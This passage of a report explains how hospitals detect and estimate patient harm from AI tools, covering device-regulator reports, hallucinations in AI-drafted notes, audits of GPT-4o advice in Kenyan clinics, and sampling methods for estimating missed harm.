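Most systems therefore pass their flags to a person. In the example, 698 of the 10,000 records need a reader. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 230 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to read them all. Suppose the readers recognise 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 3% of the others:

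| | Real cases found | False verdicts | Share of verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone, all 10,000 records | 88 | 297 | 23% |
| Model alone | 105 | 593 | 15% |
| Model first, then readers | 84 | 18 | 82% |

The combination finds nearly as many cases as the readers alone, in a fourteenth of the time and with far fewer false verdicts. The real gain would be smaller because the same note can lead both the model and the readers to the wrong verdict, as it can with two human reviewers. Running the same model twice would be an even weaker check because it would probably repeat its errors.

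This is the old two-stage review with software instead of nurses screening the records. The Harvard screeners sent about a quarter of the records to physicians, while the model in this example sends 7%.

### When the reference standard is wrong

All of these figures measure the software against human reviewers' judgments, which are often wrong. In the irAE-GPT study, the researchers reread 261 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real injuries the clinicians had missed. In the ambulance study, the physicians initially disagreed about 28 of the 300 records. The Calgary nurses counted a clot only if the record confirmed it. If doctors treated a suspected clot and no later note confirmed it or ruled it out, a model that flagged the patient was counted as wrong, even if the clot was real.

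Cases that the reviewers miss distort the results in two directions. Suppose 100 patients were harmed and the reviewers found 80 of them. A program finds 76 of those 80 and another 10 that the reviewers missed. Its measured sensitivity is 76 / 80, or 95%, but its true sensitivity is 86 / 100, or 86%. The 10 extra cases count as false alarms, which makes its positive predictive value look lower than it is.

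Rereading the false alarms, as Bejan and colleagues did, corrects only the second problem. It can show that the program was right about some of them, but it can't reveal the 10 patients whom both the program and the reviewers missed. Researchers would also have to reread a random sample of the records in which neither had found anything.

Most programs have also had few tests outside the hospital where they were built. *AI-Driven Approaches for Adverse Event Detection* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, most of which used data from a single hospital or a very specific clinical setting. A program may depend on one hospital's abbreviations or note layout.

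### Finding more harm and causing less

Software can clearly find harm that nobody reported. De Micco and colleagues describe a program that searched nearly 300,000 clinical notes and found 34 serious incidents that staff had not reported to the hospital's management. It is much less clear whether patients are harmed less in hospitals with such software.

Zitu and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of cancer patients and found little evidence about effects in practice. None of the studies directly checked whether a flag led to the right change of treatment, such as a lower dose. The fall in injuries from known allergies at LDS Hospital is encouraging, but yearly counts from one hospital can't rule out other causes. The study of patient photographs measured slips that doctors had already corrected, not injuries. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes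 software from the company Pascal Metrics that monitors patients' records almost in real time in several hospitals. This speed gives staff a chance to limit the harm if they see the flag and act on it.

A hospital can't judge the benefit from the software's own counts. If the program finds 60 bleeds one year and 50 the next, care may have improved, but a software update or a new template for doctors' notes could also have caused the drop.

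A fairer test would introduce the software on some randomly chosen wards before the others. Reviewers who didn't know which wards had it would then read a random sample of records from both groups. They would need at least 1,100 records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 25% of patients to 20%, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

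## How errors in AI-assisted work have been found so far, 2021 to 2026

Hospitals and clinics also use AI to advise doctors, draft notes and guide surgical instruments, and these systems make mistakes. Regulators and safety organisations have mostly collected reports of these mistakes, while several research teams have reviewed samples of what the AI produced. In one group of Kenyan clinics, reports were collected and samples were reviewed at the same time.

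### Reports to device regulators

In the United States, many medical AI products are legally medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of device problems. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report to it, while doctors and patients can choose to. Even a mandatory report depends on somebody noticing the problem and connecting it with the device.

Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, planned a search of American, British and Australian databases for harm from AI devices. They noted that these devices had no separate reporting process and were covered by the general one for medical devices. The Australian database has no search term for AI, so they would have to search for the word "software" and sort the results by hand.

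They expected to find especially few reports of indirect harm. Everyone in the room sees a surgical instrument break, but when a program overlooks a tumour on a scan, the harm comes through a doctor's decision and may take a year to appear. By then the patient may have a different doctor, who has no reason to ask which software the radiologist used.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises a study of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% (about 43) described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% (about 11) described near misses. There must have been far more near misses than that, but a doctor who spots and corrects a wrong result has little reason to report it to a regulator.

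Recalls are easier to turn into a rate because the number of authorised devices is public. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study that found manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices, or 4.8%. But this is a rate per product, not per patient. A recalled product might have had ten users or a million, and the fault might never have hurt anyone.

Software also changes after it goes on sale. Another study they cite found that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. A report that names the device but not the version may describe a fault that the manufacturer has already fixed, or one that an update has just introduced.

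### One device before and after AI

In February 2026 Reuters described a surgical device for which reports of problems rose sharply after the manufacturer added AI. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

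According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred because the system gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them independently.

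The company is right that the reports don't establish a cause. They don't establish a rate either, because nobody has published the number of operations alongside them. Reports per year rose about ninefold, from eight in three years (about 2.7 a year) to 100 in roughly four years (25 a year). If surgeons also used the system nine times as often after 2021, reports per operation did not change. If they used it only twice as often, reports per operation rose nearly fivefold.

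Even after accounting for the number of operations, some of the increase could come from people reporting more readily, for example after hearing about the lawsuits. A jump this large is still a good reason to investigate. Reviewers could randomly sample operations from before and after the change and compare how often the displayed position was wrong, if the system saved it.

### Why staff may not know that AI was involved

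Suppose an AI system had drafted the Monday order in the invented case of the woman who bled after an overdose of blood thinner. The system took a weight of 90 kilograms from an old note, and the doctor read and signed the draft. On Thursday a nurse noticed that the woman weighed 60 kilograms and reported the wrong weight. Because the order carried the doctor's name, the hospital recorded a prescribing error by a doctor.

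The nurse has done everything a reporting system requires, but the hospital still doesn't learn that the software copied an old weight into the order. If the software does this to other patients' orders too, the hospital will see what look like unrelated mistakes by different doctors.

Nicoleta Economou, who directs the AI evaluation programme at Duke Health, warns in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that an AI system can repeat the same error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it. Patients and frontline staff may not know that AI is influencing care. Duke manages more than 100 algorithms. It is adding a flag to its safety reports so staff can indicate that AI was involved, and clinicians who understand AI help review the reports.

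MedStar Health, another American health system, also lets staff mark a safety report as related to AI. Raj Ratwani, who directs its centre for human factors, calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem that the AI caused.

Staff can still overlook mistakes in work they know AI produced. Ratwani cites simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. An image-based explanation of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

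Physicians must both notice an AI error and report it for the hospital to receive a report. If they notice 25 of 100 errors and report one in ten of those, the hospital receives two or three reports. If physicians reported twice as many of the errors they noticed, the hospital would still hear about only 5 of the 100.

### Asking the safety leaders

In August 2026 ECRI (2026), an American patient safety non-profit, asked health care providers to report suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught in time. Its network has collected confidential reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who sent it.

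ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The 35% may be the most informative figure, because finding out about errors is a large part of these people's jobs. The survey counts people, not outputs, so it can't show how often AI is wrong. A manager who saw one bad note among 10,000 and a manager who saw hundreds would both have answered yes. People who had already encountered AI errors may also have been more willing to take part.

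ECRI says health care has no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs and how often these reach patients. ECRI could use its expanded network to find dangerous faults and warn other hospitals about them, but the network won't supply these rates because its reports will lack a denominator.

### Checking what AI writes

Ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, were the AI tools ECRI's respondents had encountered most often. Ratwani says MedStar's evaluations of scribes found several errors in each patient encounter. Some drafts left out critical information from the conversation, and others included things that did not belong in the note. Healthcare Innovation gives no sample size for these evaluations and no figure for harm.

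*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written under 18 set-ups. The clinicians found that 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the source material. They considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

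A rate per sentence can make the problem look smaller than it is to a reader of whole notes. If a note has 30 sentences and hallucinations occur at random, the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

In practice hallucinations may cluster in a few bad notes, and the share of affected notes would then be lower.

Doctors write faulty notes too, so it is important to compare the AI with them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. Two of them reviewed each summary, and both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. They rejected nine of the model's summaries, or 3.1%. The model's summaries scored about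 the same as the physicians' on correctness but were less complete.

NYU Langone Health in New York tried AI-drafted summaries for 100 admissions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Junior doctors changed less of the AI's text than of summaries written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. Light editing was therefore not a sign of accuracy in this trial. The junior doctors may have trusted the AI's text because it read well.

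A pilot at Stanford had more favourable results. TechTarget reports that 11 senior physicians received AI drafts for ten weeks, which they could use or ignore, and that the drafts had low potential for harm.

The largest of these audits used software as the reviewer. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on a summarising tool from Epic, a maker of electronic record systems. In a seven-hospital health system, the researchers built a detector that splits each summary into single statements and checks them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries as hallucinations. That is an average of about seven per summary, so most summaries could have contained at least one, and the headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading.

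The exact percentage depends on the detector's accuracy. The researchers compared its verdicts with physicians' on 295 statements, and the two disagreed on about nine. If the detector did equally badly elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were misses. The 295 statements came from only five summaries, so even this range may be too narrow. The summary of the preprint gives no rate of harm to patients.

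When the researchers had the tool summarise the same case again, only 37.9% of the pairs of summaries had the same meaning. A reviewer who produces a new summary a month later may therefore be checking a different text from the one the doctor read.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Advice is harder to audit than a summary, because reviewers have to judge both whether it was good and whether the clinician followed it. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not physicians. From 2024, the officers could press a button during a visit to get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

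In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the officer had asked for the tool's fullest advice. Kenyan physicians read the notes written before the advice, the advice, and the final notes. One physician read each record, and a second independently read about a tenth of them.

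The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). They rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Nearly half involved an unsuitable drug, and about a third left out an important possible diagnosis. The officers' own notes had raised safety concerns in 547 visits (37%) before the AI gave any advice, and the advice helped reduce the risk in 118 of these.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes, 25 fully and 42 partly. Officers reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits where their first notes had been unsafe. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

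Part of this gap may have a less worrying explanation, because officers who always ignored the AI would produce the same pattern. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that in most of them the AI had failed to object to something the officer had already written. Suppose an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and changes nothing after the AI responds. The antibiotic stays in the final notes whatever the AI said. If the AI approved it, the officer seems to have followed harmful advice, and if the AI objected, the officer has not followed helpful advice.

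The count of major concerns also depends on who read the records. One of the 30 reviewers raised 10 of the 37 concerns, while the average was just over one each.

### An earlier audit that found nothing

Penda's own quality team had checked the same version of the tool soon after its launch. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that the team scored the advice in 100 randomly selected cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little information to score. In the other 99, the advice scored 5 in 64 cases, 4 in 21 and 3 in 14, and the team judged none of it unsafe.

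If 7.8% of the responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be

(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must therefore have judged differently, unless the advice got much worse within a few months.

One likely reason is that the two groups answered different questions. Penda's team gave each response a single score, so a response with one bad recommendation among several good ones might still have earned a 4. Agweyu's reviewers asked whether each response contained anything harmful. If Penda's team would have objected only to major concerns, which the later review found in 2.5% of responses, the chance of finding none in 99 responses rises to about 8%. Penda's staff were also judging a tool that their own organisation had developed.

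### Looking for harmed patients

Harmful advice doesn't always harm a patient. Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and any safety reports for each of the 115 visits and found no adverse outcomes. But these sources could have missed a patient who got the wrong drug and then went to another clinic. In Penda's later study of the tool, fewer than four in ten patients answered the routine follow-up call.

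The number of visits was also too small to rule out harm. If none of 67 patients whose notes contained harmful advice came to harm, the true risk for such patients could still be as high as about 4%. The clinics used the tool in 36,670 visits during those three months. If the same share of these visits left harmful advice in the notes, about 1,670 visits did so, and a 4% risk would mean roughly 70 harmed patients.

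A randomised trial in the same clinics could look for harm without tracing it to a particular piece of advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Many extra failures caused by bad advice would have raised the AI group's total even if nobody had recognised the cause.

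Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences in clinics and officers between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have helped somewhat or made no difference.

There were 33 serious adverse events in the trial (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group had at least one serious event. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are consistent with a tool that prevents most serious events or one that nearly doubles them. The article's summary describes the tool as safe, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge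 in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harm.

The trial's experts also read 1,000 responses that came with red alerts, which the tool gave when it detected a serious problem in the officer's notes. They rated 42 of these (4.2%) as somewhat unsafe or worse. This rate can't be compared directly with the 7.8% in the earlier review, because the experts used a different scale and read only the most serious alerts.

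| Study | Sample | Who judged | Errors | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, record review | 1,469 visits | Physicians | Harmful advice in 7.8% of visits | No adverse outcomes found |
| Agweyu and colleagues, trial | 1,000 red alerts | Expert panel | 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe | No serious event linked to the tool in the whole trial |
| Bodanki and colleagues | 671 summaries | Software | 11.79% of statements flagged | No rate given |
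| Dutch discharge summaries | 292 pairs | Blinded clinicians | 3.1% of AI summaries rejected | Scored trust, not harm |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | Clinicians | 1.47% hallucinated | Experiment, not live care |

The error rates in the table have different units, so they can't be ranked.

### Reports and review in the same clinics

Before the trial, Penda had given the newer version to about half of its officers, again chosen at random. It ran in the background of every visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. OpenAI paid for the study of this rollout and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues collected safety reports and reviewed records from the same ten weeks and clinics, which comes close to a comparison of the two methods:

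| | Safety reports | Record review |
|---|---|---|
| Visits covered | Nearly 40,000 | Random sample of 5,666 |
| Who found the problem | Staff, often after a patient complained or came to harm | 108 physicians |
| What counted | Harm or a near miss | A clinically meaningful error, harmful or not |
| Result | 12 reports | Treatment errors in about half of visits |
| Could show that AI advice caused the problem | Yes | No |

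Seven of the 12 reports came from the AI group. In three of these, the tool had given warnings that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the officer had seen or followed them. In another three, it had failed to suggest something safer, for example when an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the seventh, the notes contained too little information for the tool to help. The AI's advice had not created a new risk in any of the reports.

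The physicians rated the patients' notes without knowing that the study was about AI. The published differences between the groups imply that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29%.

Dividing thousands of errors by 12 reports would exaggerate underreporting, because most of the errors probably did no harm and staff had no clear duty to report them. More seriously, the physicians did not see the AI's advice, so when an officer chose the wrong drug because the AI had suggested it, they counted the mistake like any other. The study therefore can't show what share of AI-caused errors staff reported.

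To measure that share, reviewers would have had to read the advice from a random sample of visits and then check whether anyone had reported the harmful recommendations. Agweyu's record review did the first part. Penda's team also searched the safety reports for the 115 visits, but it was looking for harmed patients, and the article doesn't give the number of harmful recommendations that staff had reported.

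The physicians in Korom's study also disagreed a lot, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. If two physicians each see a treatment error in half of all visits, a kappa of 0.22 means the second agrees with only about 61% of the first one's positive verdicts, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates, since the same disagreements affected both groups.

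Even that comparison has a weakness, because the tool prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Physicians who judge care from notes may score the same care higher when the note is fuller. This matters most for history-taking errors, which fell by 32%, more than any other kind.

### What the logs added

Penda also kept a log of the AI's responses, including those generated in the background for officers who did not have the tool. One safety report from the group without AI concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who died. Investigators could tell that the tool might have helped only because the log contained several red alerts, hidden from the officer, that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

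Another death involved an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and the system did not yet record whether officers had acknowledged them. The investigators could not tell whether the officer had ignored the alerts or never seen them.

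The logs also showed that officers with the tool were at first hardly acting on its alerts, a pattern that no single visit could have revealed. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. The logs didn't reveal one of the reasons, which Penda found by sending people to watch officers at work. The software was often too slow to give advice in time. After Penda sped it up and coached the officers, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

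Officers could also give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This was voluntary reporting about the AI itself and, unlike most reporting, it had a denominator. The tool gave 155,450 responses in the AI group, and officers rated 19,493 of them. They gave 1,069 a thumbs down, which is 5.5% of the rated responses but 0.7% of all responses.

If officers had rated every response and disliked the unrated ones as often as the rated ones, there would have been about 8,500 bad ratings instead of 1,069. But if they rated only the responses that annoyed or impressed them, the total could be much lower. A thumbs up also doesn't prove that the advice was right, because an officer who doesn't know the correct treatment can't tell that the AI is wrong. Physicians could have checked a random sample of a few hundred of the roughly 136,000 unrated responses to estimate how many contained harmful recommendations.

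## What a record review of AI-assisted decisions would need

None of the studies in Penda's clinics estimated both how many patients the AI's advice had harmed and how much of that harm staff had reported. An organisation could estimate both by listing the decisions, saving the right information about each, searching for clues to harm, having people judge the flagged cases, and checking a random sample of the rest. Most of these steps have published precedents. The combination is inferred from the hospital evidence, as is any part without a named source, and it has not been tested as a whole.

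### Which decisions to sample

The list that reviewers sample from should include every decision for which an AI output was available, even if staff ignored it. If reviewers sampled only decisions in which staff followed the AI, they would miss patients who were harmed because staff ignored good advice. In Agweyu and colleagues' record review, officers kept to a potentially harmful plan in 420 of the 1,469 visits, and in 362 of these the AI had given helpful guidance.

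Reviewers also need comparable decisions made without AI, which Agweyu's record review did not have. Officers in that study chose when to ask the AI for advice, and did so in 47% of all visits. Suppose 800 patients have simple problems and 200 have difficult ones. Whether or not officers ask the AI, 1% of the patients with simple problems and 4% of those with difficult ones come to harm. If officers ask about 20% of the simple cases and 80% of the difficult ones, the harm rate is 2.5% with AI and 1.2% without. The AI would appear to double the risk only because officers used it more for difficult cases.

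Random assignment prevents this, as in Penda's later studies. An organisation that won't randomise could introduce the AI in some departments before others. Either way, the organisation has to record who actually had access. During Agweyu and colleagues' trial, a faulty setting briefly gave the AI to some officers who were supposed to work without it, and another 306 visits involved more than one officer.

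The organisation must also define what counts as one decision. In the record review, the AI gave 1,880 responses in 1,469 visits, but the researchers assessed only the first response in each visit, so they did not count any harmful advice in later ones. It would be safer to treat each visit as one decision and keep all the AI's outputs from it together.

### What to save about each decision

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a set of fields for reports of AI-related incidents. The table applies most of them to the invented case of the woman who bled after an overdose of blood thinner, in the version where an AI system drafted the order.

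| Proposed field | What the hospital would record |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The drafting tool and its version that Monday |
| Intended use and setting | Drafting drug orders on a medical ward |
| Input state | A weight of 90 kilograms, copied from an old note |
| Output and uncertainty | One and a half times the right dose, with no warning |
| User's response | The doctor signed the draft unchanged |
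| Downstream action | Nurses gave the injections |
| Severity | Temporary harm that prolonged the stay |
| Exposure denominator | All orders the tool drafted that year |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin's other fields cover the affected group of patients, the corrective action and whether the event happened again. They acknowledge that nobody has validated their wider scheme in practice.

The fields were designed for incidents, but a record review needs the first six recorded for every decision, because nobody knows at the time which orders will cause harm. Reviewers can add the severity later.

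Penda's experience suggests two more fields. One is whether the output appeared on the user's screen, which investigators could not establish after an infant's death. The other is what the user had written before seeing the output. Agweyu's reviewers attributed a change to the AI only if it matched specific advice and differed from the officer's first notes. In 13 visits, officers introduced a new risk that did not come from the AI. Without the first notes, reviewers could have blamed the AI for these risks too.

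The organisation has to save the model's output, since the model may answer differently when someone runs it again. It also has to save the input the model received. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents involving AI agents, warns that manipulated context may be gone by the time anyone investigates. It mentions a minimum of six months for keeping logs, which is too short for harm that takes longer to appear. The man in the Harvard study whose doctor reassured him about his bleeding learned 22 months later that he had cancer.

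*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also proposes documenting why clinicians accept or reject AI advice. Busy staff would probably leave a field for these reasons blank, or choose the first option on the list. None of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, reported even how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

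### Clues that a decision went wrong

Many hospital triggers would work for AI-assisted decisions with little change. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues counted a patient's return with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned move to emergency care as a sign that treatment might have failed. A program could search for the same events.

The log adds clues about what happened between the output and the outcome. For example, if a user accepts an AI output and soon undoes it, the output may have been wrong. This possible signal is similar to the retract-and-reorder measure, which finds orders that doctors cancel and then place for another patient.

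| Trigger | Points to harm if | Innocent if |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned return within 14 days | The first visit missed the illness | The illness ran its usual course |
| Output accepted, then undone within a day | The patient had already received the wrong drug | The patient's condition changed |
| Final diagnosis contradicts the output | The advice delayed treatment | The doctor had ignored the advice |
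| Visit closed with a serious alert unresolved | The danger was real | The alert was a false alarm |

In *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026) describe a planned review of cases in which a test result contradicted their program's prediction. The program predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, so that emergency doctors can skip cultures unlikely to find anything. The researchers will run it on past patients' records from a Dutch hospital and select patients whose culture was positive although the program put the chance below 5%, leaving out contaminated samples.

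About 11% of cultures are truly positive, and the program detected more than 95% of these in earlier tests. Reviewers should therefore have to read only the positives it misses, about 0.6% of cases (0.11 × 0.05). For each one, they will answer nine questions about antibiotics, further tests, the patient's outcome, overall harm and cost.

The trigger works on past patients because their doctors took the cultures anyway. Once doctors start following the program's advice, they will skip the tests that could have proved it wrong, and the trigger will rarely fire. A hospital could still take cultures from a small random share of the patients whom the program rates as low-risk. It could also search for patients who return with a serious infection.

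Some triggers exist only where AI was used, so the program will flag more of the AI-assisted decisions. This does not bias the comparison with unassisted decisions if reviewers also sample the unflagged decisions in both groups.

### Judging harm before looking for AI

A trained screener first checks whether each trigger has an innocent explanation. Two reviewers then independently read the remaining cases and decide whether the person came to harm and whether the decision contributed. At this stage they should not know whether AI was involved, because a reviewer who distrusts AI may be quicker to blame the decision. They also should not see which trigger flagged the case, since one such as "output accepted, then undone" would reveal that AI was involved.

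The Kenyan trial came close to this. Its expert panel worked from summaries that did not identify the officer's group, and could not see the AI's advice when classifying treatment failures. Two experts judged each event, and a third decided if they disagreed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes another way to hide which group a case came from. The researchers had the AI produce suggestions for every case, even when the physician never saw them, so the judges received the same kind of file for both groups.

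Blinding can fail if AI-drafted notes are longer or have a recognisable style. The organisation can check by asking reviewers to guess whether AI was involved. If half the decisions involved AI and reviewers guess right 80% of the time, they were not really blinded.

Once the reviewers have recorded their verdict on harm, they open the log and choose one of four explanations:

- The output was wrong and the user followed it.
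- The user had already made a mistake and the output did not warn of it.
- The output was right and the user ignored it.
- The output had nothing to do with the harm.

In the woman's case, the reviewers first agree that the overdose contributed to her bleed. They then see in the log that the tool copied the old weight and the doctor signed the draft, so they choose the first explanation. If the doctor had typed 90 kilograms himself and the tool had approved the order, they would choose the second. The injury would be the same, but the remedy would be a new check instead of a correction to how the tool finds a patient's weight.

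Reviewers should record harmless errors separately from harmful ones, because an error rate alone can make a tool look more dangerous than it is. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* examined an AI tool for screening colon biopsies that missed abnormalities in 7.9% of cases. Most of these errors would not have harmed the patient, often because another biopsy from the same patient showed the abnormality.

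Reviewers also need to pass a demanding test before they start. In Agweyu's record review, the 30 physicians had to score practice records, but they could pass with up to half of their answers one point off the agreed ones. All 30 passed, including the one who later raised more than a quarter of the major safety concerns.

### Estimating what the triggers missed

Suppose a hospital makes 100,000 AI-assisted decisions in a year and its triggers flag 4,000 of them. Reviewers read a random 400 of the flagged decisions and find harm in 60. They also read a random 1,000 of the 96,000 unflagged decisions and find harm in 5. Staff file 30 voluntary reports, each about a different harmful decision.

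harm among flagged decisions: 4,000 × 60 / 400 = 600

harm among unflagged decisions: 96,000 × 5 / 1,000 = 480

total: 600 + 480 = 1,080, or about 1.1% of decisions

sensitivity of the triggers: 600 / 1,080 ≈ 56%

share reported by staff: 30 / 1,080 ≈ 2.8%

Reviewers read one in ten flagged decisions but only one in 96 unflagged ones, so each harm they found in the unflagged sample represents 96 in the hospital, compared with ten for each harm in the flagged sample. Calculating the sensitivity directly from the cases they found, as 60 / 65, or 92%, would therefore overstate it.

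Cronin and Vickers show the same problem with an invented cancer screening study in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of those with a normal scan do. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 91% of cancers. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers the figure to 57%.

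The correction depends heavily on a few cases. In the hospital example, the results change as follows if reviewers find a different number of harms among the 1,000 unflagged decisions:

| Harms found in the unflagged sample | Estimated total | Sensitivity of the triggers | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 792 | 76% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 984 | 61% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 1,080 | 56% | 2.8% |
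| 6 | 1,176 | 51% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1,560 | 38% | 1.9% |

The 95% confidence interval for 5 in 1,000 runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, or 160 to 1,120 harms among the unflagged decisions. If we treat the 600 flagged harms as exact, the total is between about 760 and 1,720, and the sensitivity is between 35% and 79%. The unflagged sample accounts for about 90% of the variance of the total, and the flagged sample accounts for the rest.

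The hospital therefore can't tell how good its triggers are, but it can be confident that staff report very little of the harm, because the reported share is between 1.7% and 4.0% across the same range.

Reading more unflagged records would make the estimate more precise. If reviewers read 4,000 and found 20 harms, the estimate for the unflagged decisions would still be 480, but with a narrower interval of about 290 to 740. The sensitivity would lie between 45% and 67%.

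Reviewers' mistakes matter more among unflagged decisions than anywhere else in the design, because harm is so rare there. If each reviewer wrongly sees harm in 3% of harmless records, two independent reviewers would still wrongly agree on about 1 of the 1,000 records in the unflagged sample. That mistake would add 96 harms to the estimate, so a panel should examine every harm found in that sample.

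The comparison with unassisted decisions has the same weakness. If a similar review of 100,000 decisions made without AI estimated 700 harms instead of 1,080, the difference could easily be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues report that their trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths. A record review is better for finding what goes wrong and how much of it staff report than for showing whether AI makes rare harm more or less common.

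Organisations with few enough records can review them all instead of extrapolating from a sample. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* describes a study of 480 patients in which researchers also examined all 164 records without a trigger. They found 4 drug injuries in those records, compared with 138 among the flagged patients, and calculated a sensitivity of 97.2%. Because they read every unflagged record, they could count each missed injury once instead of scaling it up to estimate a total. Reviewing every record would not be feasible for 100,000 decisions.

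### What it means to find nothing

If reviewers find no harm in the unflagged sample, the formula gives the triggers a sensitivity of 100%, which is almost certainly too high. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because there were no known missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

A sample without harm still sets an upper limit on how common harm is. If a share p of decisions caused harm, the chance of finding none in n reviews would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one at which that chance is 5%:

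(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

| Reviews without harm | Harm rate could still be | Harms among 96,000 unflagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,880 |
| 300 | 1% | 960 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 288 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 96 |

If reviewers found 600 harms among the flagged decisions and none among 1,000 unflagged ones, the hospital could say that its triggers probably catch at least two-thirds of the harm (600 / 888 ≈ 68%).

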